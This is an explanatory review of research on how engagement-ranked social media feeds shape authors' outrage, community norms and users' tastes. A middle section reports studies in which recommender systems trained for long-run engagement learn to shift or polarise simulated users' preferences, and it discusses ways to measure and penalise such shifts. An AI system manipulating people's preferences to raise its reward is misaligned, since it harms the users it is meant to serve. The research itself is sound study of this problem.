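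The best-known accounts of authors changing what they published date from after Facebook adopted MSI, the metric that heavily favoured comments, in 2018. According to Hagey and Horwitz, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, emailed a complaint to a senior Facebook official that autumn. He cited a BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying, which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people who criticised BuzzFeed for publishing it or argued with each other about race. BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles about self-care and animals had trouble reaching people. Peretti wrote that junk science and gross images also did well, and that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

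The email is Peretti's own account, though he drew on BuzzFeed's figures. He had a commercial interest in the ranking because BuzzFeed relied on Facebook for readers, and its traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of 2018 from the previous six months. He described an incentive, but the published extracts don't show how far BuzzFeed changed what it produced.

In an internal report from April 2019, two Facebook researchers described how political parties had responded to the ranking change. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half positive and half negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties said that they tried to avoid harsh attacks on opponents but that "you use what works". The researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India. Some European parties said they had shifted their policy positions towards ones that did better on Facebook.

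These accounts are also the parties' own reports of their behaviour. The documents don't name the Polish party, so outsiders can't check its account by counting its posts, and a party that wants to attack its rivals may find it convenient to blame an algorithm. But the accounts are more credible because the parties were admitting to something unflattering and the complaints came from several countries.

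Hagey and Horwitz also cite Constella Intelligence, a digital risk company, which found that the percentage of insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish social and political debate rose by 43% in the 15 months after clashes over Catalan separatism in autumn 2017. The ranking change happened during that period, but the separatist crisis would probably have made political debate angrier even without it.

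### After a post goes viral

There are better measurements of how authors respond to sudden success. In *Effect of Popularity Shocks on User Behavior*, Gurjar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) analysed 18.9 million posts by 30,969 users of an unnamed photo- and video-sharing platform. They looked for the first day on which a user's views were at least 50 times the user's running average and at least 1.5 million above it. About 37% of users had such a day.

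Users posted more often just after this "shock" than just before it, although the increase soon faded. Their posts also became more like the ones that had gone viral. The researchers turned captions into lists of numbers and compared them on a scale where 1 means the same. Average similarity to captions from the day of the shock rose from 0.63 in the week before to 0.71 in the week after.

The cause of these changes is less certain. Users were already posting more in the days before the shock, and the method is more likely to pick out days on which someone posted a lot because it adds up all of a day's views. A new trend could also make later captions resemble the viral ones, even if the author learned nothing from the success.

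Half of the users saw their views fall below a tenth of their peak within five days and stay there. People who posted often and stayed close to the subject of the viral post tended to keep their audience longer, but those whose consecutive posts were very similar lost it sooner. An author who noticed this would have reason to keep producing variations on whatever had worked. The sample came from subjects such as pets, cooking and fitness, so the study is evidence that people imitate their own successes in general. It didn't test whether they become more willing to break a community's norms.

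### Learning to express outrage

Psychologists have studied this kind of learning for moral outrage, which combines anger or disgust at a perceived wrong with blame or a wish to punish. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, began with 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 Twitter users. Half of the users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation hearings for the US Supreme Court. The rest, who were less politically engaged, had tweeted about a passenger whom United Airlines had forcibly removed from a plane.

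The researchers trained a classifier to recognise outrage, then checked whether likes and shares for a user's outraged tweets on one day predicted more outrage on the next day they tweeted. They adjusted for the user's followers, how much the user tweeted, reactions to their other tweets, and their outrage over the previous week. When feedback for outrage doubled, users expressed 2–3% more outrage the next day they tweeted.

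Brady and colleagues argue that this small effect could add up across a large network, but their main estimate covers the response to a single day's feedback, not the accumulation. In both groups, users expressed more outrage after their outraged tweets had done better than in the previous week. Doing worse than usual had no consistent effect. If people learn more from approval than from being ignored, they could keep expressing outrage after the rewards stop.

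Two experiments, each with 120 participants, tested cause and effect more directly. Participants scrolled through 12 tweets from an unfamiliar network. One randomly chosen group saw a feed in which three-quarters of the tweets expressed outrage, while the other participants saw only neutral tweets. Each participant then chose 30 times which of two tweets to post, with an incentive to collect likes.

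In their first choice, before any likes, people who had seen the outraged feed favoured the outraged tweet by odds of about 5 to 1, while those who had seen the neutral feed favoured the neutral tweet by 1.7 to 1. In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes, and both groups increasingly chose them. In the second, the group that had seen the neutral feed earned more likes for neutral tweets and increasingly chose those. The same learning process can reinforce calm discussion if calm posts earn more likes.

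The experiments are good evidence that likes and examples affect choices, but participants picked ready-made tweets in a game that rewarded popularity. People who write under their own names for friends may be more cautious.

None of the four studies varied how a feed ranked posts. Molly Crockett, the senior author, therefore went further than the data in calling the amplification of outrage "a clear consequence of social media's business model", as reported in the British Psychological Society's *"Liking" outraged posts encourages people to express more outrage in the future*. A ranking can affect this kind of learning by changing how many people see a post and so can like it. If a feed doubled the audience for outraged tweets and the same proportion of readers reacted, the Twitter estimate would imply a 2–3% increase in outrage the next time the author tweeted.

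### How a misread crowd can shift a norm

Members also learn what is normal from how other people seem to feel, and they can misjudge those feelings. For *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2023) contacted people within 15 minutes of their tweeting about American politics and asked how outraged they had felt. Other people then read the tweets and guessed. Across three studies, the guesses were about 0.6 points too high on a seven-point scale. Readers did not overestimate happiness in the same way. Readers who used social media more to learn about politics tended to overestimate outrage more, though the correlation was only about 0.2.

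The researchers then showed 600 people one of two feeds. The people who wrote the tweets in both feeds had reported similar levels of outrage, but one feed contained tweets whose writers' outrage earlier readers had greatly overestimated. People who saw that feed rated the whole network's outrage at 5.8 out of 7, compared with 3.5 for the other feed. In another experiment with 1,200 people, those who saw the feed of overestimated tweets also thought it more appropriate to post outraged tweets to that network. Carriere (2026), in *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"*, found that a processing error had duplicated observations in the first three studies. He reproduced the results after correcting the error, which makes the analysis more trustworthy but adds no new participants.

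Some authors may have written more angrily than they felt, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from readers misjudging them. This matters less for a community's norms than it seems, because other members can see only the words.

A norm can shift this way even if no one's private views change. Members who think everyone else is outraged may exaggerate their own outrage to fit in, which researchers call preference falsification. Those who dislike the tone may keep quiet because they think they are in the minority, and their silence makes the outrage look more widely shared than it is.

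Suppose 20 members of a group of 100 like harsh posts and the other 80 don't. Everyone posts equally often, and members judge the norm by what they see. Of the 80, 15 will post harshly if at least 40% of what they see is harsh, another 25 will do so at 55%, and the remaining 40 never will. The table shows what happens if the feed starts showing each harsh post three times as often as other posts.

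| Stage | Members who post harshly | Harsh share of what members see |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral feed | 20 | 20% |
| Feed begins to favour harsh posts | 20 | 43% |
| First 15 conform | 35 | 62% |
| Next 25 conform | 60 | 82% |
| Neutral feed restored | 60 | 60% |

Sixty people now write harsh posts, though only 20 ever liked them. Restoring the neutral feed doesn't reverse the change, because the members' own posts keep the harsh share above both thresholds. Overestimating outrage could also start the process, even with a neutral feed. If members of the original group mistook a quarter of the ordinary posts for harsh ones, they would think 40% were harsh, enough for the first 15 to conform.

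The thresholds are invented, and real members also learn from moderators, written rules and private conversations. But *Cura* (He, Gordon and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar process in its review of earlier research on online communities. Members copy the behaviour they see, and violations tend to attract engagement, so visible rule-breaking can encourage more of it.

### Creators who compete for engagement

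Professional authors may care less about fitting in than about winning an audience. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model them as competitors who each produce one item and choose how much to invest in quality and in "gaming", meaning tricks such as clickbait that raise engagement but annoy readers. In their simplest example:

Engagement = quality + gaming

Reader's benefit = quality − gaming/t + α

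Creator's cost = quality + γ × gaming

Here t is the reader's tolerance for tricks, α is the benefit to the reader of an item made with no effort, and γ, which is less than 1, is the effort gaming takes relative to quality. The platform shows the most engaging item whose benefit to the reader isn't negative, since the reader would refuse anything worse. A creator earns 1 for being shown.

Gaming the feed with clickbait is an easier way to raise engagement than improving quality, so creators use as much of it as readers will accept. To use more, they have to add enough quality to keep readers from leaving. The best-made items therefore tend to have the most clickbait.

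Solving the model for two creators and identical readers, with t and α both set to 1, gives these averages for the item shown:

| Ranking | Quality | Reader's benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement, gaming free (γ = 0) | 0.67 | 0 |
| Engagement, gaming cheap (γ = 0.1) | 0.52 | 0.003 |
| Engagement, gaming dearer (γ = 0.5) | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Quality | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Random choice (γ above 0) | 0 | 1 |

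In this model, ranking by engagement produces as much quality as ranking by quality directly if tricks take no effort, because creators put all their effort into making the tricks tolerable. Immorlica and colleagues prove that it produces less quality if tricks do take effort. But readers gain almost nothing from the quality, since the tricks cancel out its value, and would be better off with random recommendations, which give creators no reason to use tricks or make any effort.

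The model also implies that quality can fall when clickbait takes more resources to produce, because creators then have fewer left for quality. If readers differ in how much clickbait they tolerate, ranking on quality can sometimes produce more total engagement than ranking on engagement, so even a platform that cares only about engagement might have reason to switch.

These results depend on readers recognising a bad item before they consume it. A misleading headline works because they can't, and a creator who can fool readers has less need to add quality. The model also includes only the benefit to the reader. If a quarrelsome post amuses its reader but makes work for a moderator, nothing obliges the author to make up for that work with better content. Competition therefore protects a community's norms less well than it protects readers from obviously bad items.

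Immorlica and colleagues used tweets rated by 1,730 people to test whether quality and gaming rise together. They measured gaming by how angry the reader judged the author to be, and quality by the number of likes. In Twitter's engagement-ranked feed, the correlation was positive but weak, at 0.13. Likes are a doubtful measure of quality here, because people may like a tweet for its anger. The result fits the model, but it would also fit the simpler explanation that anger attracts likes.

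### Words chosen to get past a filter

Authors also adjust to what they think a platform will remove or demote. If they suspect that a classifier reacts to a word, they may misspell it or use a euphemism, such as "unalive" for "kill". Platforms seldom explain why a post did badly, so a rumour that a word reduces reach can change how people write even if the rumour is false.

When members use a substitute word to avoid a filter, others pick it up and newcomers learn it as ordinary vocabulary, so it may survive long after the filter changes. In a bereavement support group, some members may find a jokey euphemism for suicide hurtful, and people who search for the usual word may miss the discussion. Moderators who rely on keyword tools have to keep adding new terms. The practice is hard to measure because counts made with a classifier leave out any new words it misses.

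In this case people do intend to get around a limit, though the ranking system that spreads their wording needn't.

### Whether the same drift would happen without ranking

People sought approval and copied their neighbours long before ranked feeds existed, so human attention and social reward might produce the same drift on their own. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* (2025) cites earlier research on Twitter debates in which each word that was both moral and emotional raised a tweet's expected retweets by about 20%. At that rate, three such words would raise them by about 73%. People choose whether to share a tweet, but the ranking affects who sees it.

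The tweets that Immorlica and colleagues analysed support the same conclusion. Anger and likes were also correlated in the chronological feed (0.09), and for political tweets the correlation was stronger there (0.14) than in the ranked feed (0.09). But a tweet's likes come from everyone who has seen it, including people who found it in a ranked feed, so ranking also influences the chronological figures.

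Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, simulated a platform by using a language model to play 500 users with profiles based on an American election survey. The agents could post about the news, repost and follow each other. They mostly followed members of their own party, and a tenth of the agents attracted 75–80% of all followers. More partisan agents gained slightly more followers, with an average correlation of 0.11, though in one of the five runs it was almost zero.

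Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise "in the absence of recommendation algorithms". However, half of each agent's timeline consisted of heavily reposted material from accounts it didn't follow, which is a simple form of engagement-based ranking. Their chronological version is a better test because it showed the newest posts from those accounts instead. In that version, the most-followed agent had 56 followers on average, down from 203, but the link between partisanship and influence became stronger. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts may stand out more against a neutral background.

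The simulation suggests that removing engagement-based ranking would spread attention more evenly without making moderate voices more influential. But favouring posts that software rated as empathetic or well reasoned substantially weakened the link between partisanship and influence in the simulation.

Language models may not behave like people, and Larooij and Törnberg present their findings as a starting point for further research. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) gives such simulations a similarly modest role, that of comparing possible platform changes before researchers test them on people. Larooij and Törnberg's results also concern who gained followers and reposts, not whether agents began to write differently, so they don't directly test the drift in authors' behaviour.

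The parties' accounts are the strongest reason to think that ranking has an effect beyond that of social reward. Facebook changed its weights in 2018, while people's appetite for conflict presumably stayed much the same. If the Polish party estimated the shift accurately and was right about its cause, social reward alone can't explain it. But the estimate is unverified and the party is unnamed. A direct test would randomly assign authors to have their posts ranked in different ways for several months, then compare what they wrote.

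## Whether recommenders change the users they predict

Readers may adapt to a feed as much as authors do. Critics of engagement-based ranking often say that it changes what people want, and that platforms train their systems in a way that encourages this. Their charge combines three claims:

- narrowing: the feed shows a user a smaller range of material than the user would otherwise see
- preference shift: what the feed shows changes what the user wants
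- incentive: the training process gives the system a higher score for causing such changes

Only the claim about incentives describes a pressure to manipulate people. A feed can narrow what someone sees without changing their tastes. A chronological feed, which involves no training, can still change tastes, because people may come to like what they see often. A system can also have an incentive to change people and fail to do so.

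*Consensus or conflict?*, a review of research on recommenders and polarisation, concludes that the evidence better supports narrowed exposure, or exposure that differs between users, than total enclosure in a "filter bubble". The claims about preferences and incentives are harder to test than the claim about narrowing.

### Why a longer horizon matters

Suppose a member of a gardening group has a 50% chance of clicking on a planting tip and a 30% chance of clicking on a post about a feud between two other members. Seeing one feud post makes the member curious about the next, which raises the chance of clicking on it to 80%. The feed shows the member two posts.

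| Posts shown | Expected clicks | Expected clicks at the member's original tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Tip, then tip | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Tip, then feud | 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Feud, then tip | 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Feud, then feud | 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 | 0.6 |

A system that ranks by the next click shows two tips. Its training compares each prediction with the response to that one post, so a post gets no credit for what the member does afterwards. A system that maximises total clicks shows two feud posts, because the first gets 0.2 fewer clicks than a tip would and the second gets 0.3 more. If later clicks count for less, the feud posts still score higher as long as a click on the second post is worth more than two-thirds of a click on the first. Over ten posts, feud posts get 7.5 clicks and tips get 5.

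The usual way to train for a total like this is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which sequence of actions brings the most reward. The system only has to find that feud posts tend to precede more clicks, and it can do so without any concept of a taste or of changing one.

A one-step system gains nothing by making that sacrifice, but it can still change people by accident. If it shows this member a feud post as an experiment, the member's interest rises to 80%, and the system will then choose feud posts because they are the most likely to get the next click.

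### Incentives that training can expose

A recommender can become more accurate by predicting its users better or by making them easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when training leads a system to make users easier to predict. It calls an incentive "hidden" if changing users would improve the system's performance but the training method wouldn't teach the system to do so. In the gardening example, the incentive exists in both cases, but it is hidden from the system that learns only from the next click.

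Krueger and colleagues built simple tests of whether an incentive stays hidden. In one, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the agent half a point in the current round and gains it a full point in the next, so an agent that learns only from the current round should defect every time. Agents given ordinary training nearly always defected.

The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each agent still learned only from its current reward, yet many began to cooperate, particularly in large populations with frequent replacements. Agents that happened to cooperate scored well because they benefited from their own earlier cooperation, so the outer loop copied them.

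Even without an outer loop, an algorithm set to ignore the future did not always act short-sightedly. Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs with this setting. Its current move usually matched its previous one, so it credited the current move with a reward that the previous one had earned.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news feed. Users became more interested in the topic of whichever article the recommender put at the top, so their interests would drift under any training method. But the outer loop made the recommenders accurate sooner and moved users' interests further. Among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, those trained with the outer loop caused more drift than equally accurate ones trained without it. The mix of users also changed, because those who disliked the top article came back less often. After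 a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user remained.

A remedy called context swapping moves each agent between copies of the environment, so that it isn't there to benefit from its own earlier actions. It largely worked in the simple tests but not in the news feed.

Platforms run something like an outer loop when they test two versions of a ranking for several weeks and keep the one that brings more users back. Even if both versions predict only the next click, the test would favour one that happened to shift users' tastes in a way that made them return more often. This extends the argument beyond what Krueger and colleagues tested. The selection would also be much weaker, because a company compares a few versions at a time instead of repeatedly replacing a fifth of a population of models, as their experiments did.

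### Simulated users who can be pushed

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, define "user tampering" as a recommender's manipulation of users' opinions to increase long-term engagement. They call tampering "learnable" if the system could get more reward by influencing the user's interests. A system "exploits" tampering only if it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned in a world where recommendations couldn't affect those interests. The distinction is useful but hard to apply to a live platform, because it requires a comparison with that hypothetical world.

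In one simulation, a Q-learning recommender made 30 consecutive choices among a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing news source. It learned from five simulated users. The "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on one from each of the other two sources. Articles from the opposing side made users more likely to click on their own side's articles, up to a 75% chance.

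For left-wing users, the recommender learned to start with left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed the user's leaning. It then showed mainly right-wing articles for about a quarter of the session and left-wing ones for the rest. For the strong-left user, each right-wing article reduced expected clicks by 0.3 or more, but each later left-wing article could increase them by up to 0.35. The recommender did the reverse with right-wing users. It mostly gave the centrist user centrist articles, since the simulation offered no way to polarise that user.

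The recommender's only inputs were counts of the articles it had shown from each source and the clicks each source had received. It had no representation of political opinion, so the result is evidence that training selected a pattern that earned high rewards, not that the recommender intended to polarise anyone. A simple alternative strategy, which recommended at random for the first third of the session and then used only the source that had done best, earned similar rewards. Even so, repeated training runs kept producing the polarising strategy.

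Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, looked for a way to measure such shifts before a platform deploys a system. They scored the items that simulated users chose against the users' preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed with a random feed, which stands in for how tastes might change naturally.

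| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Preferences after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The system trained by reinforcement learning achieved the highest engagement, but users got nothing of value from it, judged by their initial preferences. The one-step system also shifted users' preferences, though less. Adding the other two scores to the training objective largely prevented the shift. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but the resulting engagement score of 5.28 is 30% below the unpenalised version's, though only 8% below the one-step system's.

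A real platform can't observe preferences directly, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from past choices. The model ranked the recommenders in the right order, but it estimated that the unpenalised system scored 1.28 when judged by users' initial preferences, when the true score was −0.08. A company that relied on the model would therefore have underestimated the harm.

In all these simulations, the researchers gave the users the weakness that the recommenders exploited. Carroll and colleagues made their users more predictable when their tastes reached certain points, and made them drift towards tastes that the feed could easily satisfy. They acknowledge choosing a set-up in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive. The simulations are good evidence that training can find such a weakness where one exists, but they can't show how common or strong it is in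 people.

### Long-run objectives in working feeds

The incentive matters only if platforms train for long-run engagement. Carroll and colleagues cite work at YouTube and Meta in which reinforcement learning brought large gains on real services. But *RecoMind* (2025), which proposes a way to train such systems in simulation with fewer resources, calls the move from supervised learning to reinforcement learning "costly, risky, and resource-intensive".

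*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to pursue long-run engagement on Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, without reinforcement learning. The ranking models predict both how users will respond to the next image and what they will do later in the session. An image gets credit if the user goes on to save, download or screenshot other images, and loses credit if the user opens it and leaves almost immediately. In tests on Pinterest's home feed, rewarding later downloads and screenshots increased sessions with meaningful activity by 0.36% and weekly users by about 0.1%.

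These models can have the same incentive as the system that showed feud posts. If the gardening group's feed predicted clicks on both posts, it would score the feud post at 1.1 and the tip at 1.0. The incentive therefore depends more on the goal and the time horizon than on the learning method, so whether a platform uses reinforcement learning is a poor indicator of the incentive.

Pinterest's set-up limits the danger in some ways. The system gets credit mostly for later behaviour within one session or day, which is too short to reward a slow change in taste. Its engineers also choose weights that keep immediate engagement steady, so the system can't give up many clicks now for more later, at least on average. However, the engineers use month-long experiments to decide which versions to keep. An early version of the penalty for abandoned images improved the home feed's overall figures, but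 when the engineers measured for longer, they found worse engagement and retention among less active users and revised it.

Another of Pinterest's rewards goes to images that engage users outside their established interests. This reward increased the share of weekly users who engaged with two or more kinds of interest by 0.18%. It may have helped people discover things they already would have liked, or given them new tastes. The figures would look the same in either case, and Wang and colleagues report nothing that amounts to manipulation.

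The celebrity sleep reminders that kept people up later on a Chinese video platform raise the same difficulty. Luo and colleagues think the campaign revealed a taste for celebrities that users already had. But if the reminders had created that taste, the system would also have recorded more interest afterwards and adjusted the feed to match. Telling the two apart would require measuring interest outside the feed, such as with a survey before and after the campaign.

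### The evidence from YouTube

Most field research on whether recommendations change people concerns politics on YouTube, where critics such as the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued that the algorithm led viewers to ever more extreme videos. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reviews this research and reports mixed results. Ribeiro and colleagues followed nearly six million commenters and found that people who commented on moderately fringe channels were more likely to comment later on "alt-right" ones. Haroon and colleagues used 100,000 automated accounts and concluded that YouTube directed right-wing users to extreme content.

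Neither result shows that recommendations changed what anyone wanted. The commenters may have been moving to the right for other reasons, and automated accounts can only record what YouTube offers. Chen and colleagues tracked the browsing of a national sample and found that people seldom watched extreme videos, and those who did tended to already subscribe to the channels. A recommendation may still have introduced them to those channels.

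Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tried to separate the algorithm's effect from the viewer's choices. They took 125 viewing histories from a panel of 87,988 Americans, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right channels. For each history, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos from it, so YouTube had the same information about all four. One account then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had chosen. The other three followed recommendations. One took the top video in the sidebar, one took a random video from the sidebar, and one took a random video from the homepage.

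The accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos, on average, than the real people had. The gap was widest for people who watched the most far-right material, and it hardly changed as the session went on, which is evidence against a steady shift towards more extreme videos. In another test, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations almost vanished from the sidebar within about 30 videos, but they lasted longer on the homepage, especially for accounts with a long far-right history.

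This is strong evidence that YouTube's algorithm, at least since the company changed it in 2019, doesn't generally push viewers further than they would go themselves. It is weaker evidence about whether recommendations change preferences, because Hosseinmardi and colleagues treat the difference between a person's viewing and the recommended path as the person's own preference. If years of earlier recommendations had given someone a taste for far-right videos, they would count that taste as the person's own.

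Liu and colleagues tested the effect on people directly, in four experiments with 8,883 participants. In the main design, participants watched an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage on a copy of YouTube, then chose up to four more from sets of four recommendations. In one condition, three of the four recommendations shared the slant of the last video, and in the other, two did. The slanted recommendations changed what people watched and how long they stayed, but did not detectably polarise their attitudes. Showing people increasingly extreme videos, instead of videos that stayed at the same level of extremity, also had little effect. The opening video did affect the attitudes of moderates, so the experiments could detect at least some changes.

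Liu and colleagues accept that they can't rule out effects from long exposure, on small vulnerable groups or from YouTube's earlier algorithms. Their sessions lasted 15 to 30 minutes, while someone who watches for half an hour a day sees about 180 hours of video a year. They measured viewers' opinions about policy, political opponents and the media, but not their appetite for slanted videos. If a recommender is trained to increase long-run engagement, a bigger appetite would serve that goal even if the viewer's opinions stayed the same.

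The YouTube studies therefore indicate that rapid mass radicalisation is unlikely, but they provide little evidence about slow changes in taste. They also don't test the claim about incentives, because outsiders can't see how the company trains its system or which outcomes it rewards.

### When a community's own judgement shifts

Small shifts in preference could matter to a community if many members changed together, because a norm depends on what members expect and are willing to enforce. People may go along with a harsher tone while privately disliking it, but if their tastes change, they no longer object even in private.

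Carvalho (2022), in *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem*, simulated a society in which people either cooperate with their neighbours or cheat them, and tend to copy neighbours who do better. Someone with a cheating neighbour can ask the recommender for a new one, and each replacement counts as engagement. Replacements were most frequent when the recommender always suggested cheats, because dissatisfied users kept asking for new neighbours, and least frequent when it always suggested cooperators. Always suggesting cheats also drove the society towards universal cheating. When Carvalho trained recommenders to maximise engagement, the society usually did worse than with recommenders trained to maximise cooperation. In this model, engagement rises with dissatisfaction, but on real platforms only some kinds of engagement do.

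Preference shifts also make it harder to find out whether a community accepts the changes a feed has caused. Imagine a group of 100 members, 70 of whom want a rule against insults. After a year of quarrelsome posts, 20 of the 70 have left and another 15 have come to enjoy the quarrels and no longer want the rule. That leaves 35 of the remaining 80 members, or 44%, who want it. Either change alone would have left a majority in favour. A poll would now find most members against the rule, even if everyone answered sincerely.

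The platform could not fairly cite such a poll as proof that members consent to the feed, because the feed helped to shape their answers. Satisfaction surveys have the same weakness. A better check would compare the group with similar groups whose feeds were ranked differently, and would also survey the people who left.

Moderators could instead judge the feed by members' initial preferences, as Carroll and colleagues do. That test isn't enough on its own, because people also change their minds for good reasons. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that a system tied to old preferences would badly serve someone who had independently developed an interest in politics. Members may also welcome a change that the feed did cause. For example, a gardening group might drop its ban on beginners' questions after a feed brought in some likeable beginners, and few members would call that manipulation.

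## What experiments on real feeds have measured

Researchers study how a feed's ranking affects users by giving similar people differently ranked feeds, or by collecting two rankings for the same person.

Whether a platform's ranking increases hostility depends on the feed it is compared with. Suppose hostile posts make up 10% of a chronological feed, 15% of the platform's ordinary feed and 25% of a feed ranked by engagement with no demotions. The platform's ranking increases hostility by half compared with the chronological feed, but reduces it by 40% compared with the feed that has no demotions. An experiment that includes only the first two feeds can't separate the effect of predicting engagement from the effect of demoting bad posts.

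The findings also depend on which outcome researchers measure. They can count the posts a feed shows, ask whether users' attitudes have changed, or ask what users think their community accepts. A feed can have a large effect on which posts users see without changing their attitudes or their view of what their community accepts.

Nearly all experiments also change only scattered individuals' feeds, so they miss the way authors adapt to a new ranking.

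### Anger and hostility in two feeds

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's ranking with a chronological one for the same people in February 2023. The researchers recruited 806 American users through a crowd-working site. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and hid them while it did so. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets, mixed in random order.

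Because each person judged both sets, differences between people can't explain the results. The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely scores vary), and more sadness and anxiety, by a little over 0.2 SD each. They were also more partisan and more hostile to political opponents, by 0.24 SD each. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 SD. The audit's 2023 preprint, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, gives some differences as percentages.

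| Share of political tweets | Chronological | Twitter's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Expressing anger | 52% | 62% |
| Hostile to the side the author opposes | 38% | 46% |
| From the reader's own side | 48% | 50% |
| From the opposing side | 11% | 16% |

More than half of the political tweets were angry even in the chronological feed, so most of the anger came from accounts that people had chosen to follow, and the ranking added to it. The ranking also showed users more tweets from the other political side, so the last two rows are evidence against the idea that it sealed users off from their opponents. But after reading the ranked tweets, users felt worse about that side, by 0.17 SD.

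The ranking influences even the chronological baseline. People often follow accounts that a ranked feed has shown them, and authors may already write the kinds of posts that the ranking promotes. Both would lead the audit to understate the ranking's total effect. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users as a whole, and it covers a single fortnight.

Participants' politics might have affected whether they judged a tweet hostile, so Milli and colleagues also had GPT-4, a language model, label the same tweets. Its labels showed the same pattern. In *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023) also found that the ranking amplified emotional and toxic tweets.

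Outside auditors can't change a platform's ranking, but Bluesky, a smaller network that resembles Twitter, lets anyone build a feed. This allowed a team led by William Brady, who also led the earlier studies of outrage on Twitter, to write their own algorithms. The team randomly assigned 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for the eight weeks surrounding the 2024 presidential election, according to Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*. One feed imitated the engagement-based ranking of X and Meta, and another was chronological. The third, called "diversified extremity", reduced the prominence of the most prolific and extreme users.

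Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), an account of the same experiment from Northwestern's business school, reports 57.3% more political posts after the election, so the 80% figure may apply mainly to outrage. The larger increase after the election shows that the rate of amplification varies, depending partly on what people are posting about.

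The Bluesky result is stronger evidence than the Twitter audit that engagement-based ranking itself causes the increase, because the researchers knew exactly what their algorithm rewarded. It is weaker evidence about large platforms, because their ranking includes demotions and other adjustments that the researchers' imitation may lack, and because Bluesky's users lean to the left.

The third feed contained fewer toxic and outraged posts than the engagement-based one, and after the election its users reported enjoying Bluesky more. The two accounts differ on why toxicity fell. Northwestern says the design included "lowering the probability of toxic posts", while Kellogg Insight says the algorithm didn't moderate content and only turned down overactive accounts. If the feed penalised toxic posts directly, the fall in toxicity mostly shows that the penalty worked. If it didn't, a small number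 of accounts must supply much of the toxicity in an engagement-ranked feed.

### Whether users wanted those posts

Milli and colleagues tested whether a ranking that favours angry posts gives users what they want. They asked participants, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. Participants rated the ranked tweets very slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 SD, but they rated the political tweets that the ranking chose lower than the chronological feed's political tweets, by 0.18 SD.

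Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the platform. Yet the audit found that, by users' own account, the ranking chose political tweets less well than a list of the newest tweets would have. Engagement and stated preference therefore diverged for at least one kind of content. This supports the claim that ranking can bypass users' stated wishes, in the limited sense that it selects posts for the reactions they get.

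The researchers also re-ranked each person's twenty or so tweets by these answers and kept the top ten. The result was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's selection. Nearly all the improvement came from dropping tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. In a community with members from both sides, a feed that satisfied each member's stated preferences could therefore still contain a lot of hostility that members on the other side would object to.

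In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar gap on X in September and October 2024. They asked 715 American users how much they cared about each of 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and societal security, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. They then compared each user's ranking of the values with the ranking of those values in posts, on a scale from 1 (the same order) to −1 (the reverse).

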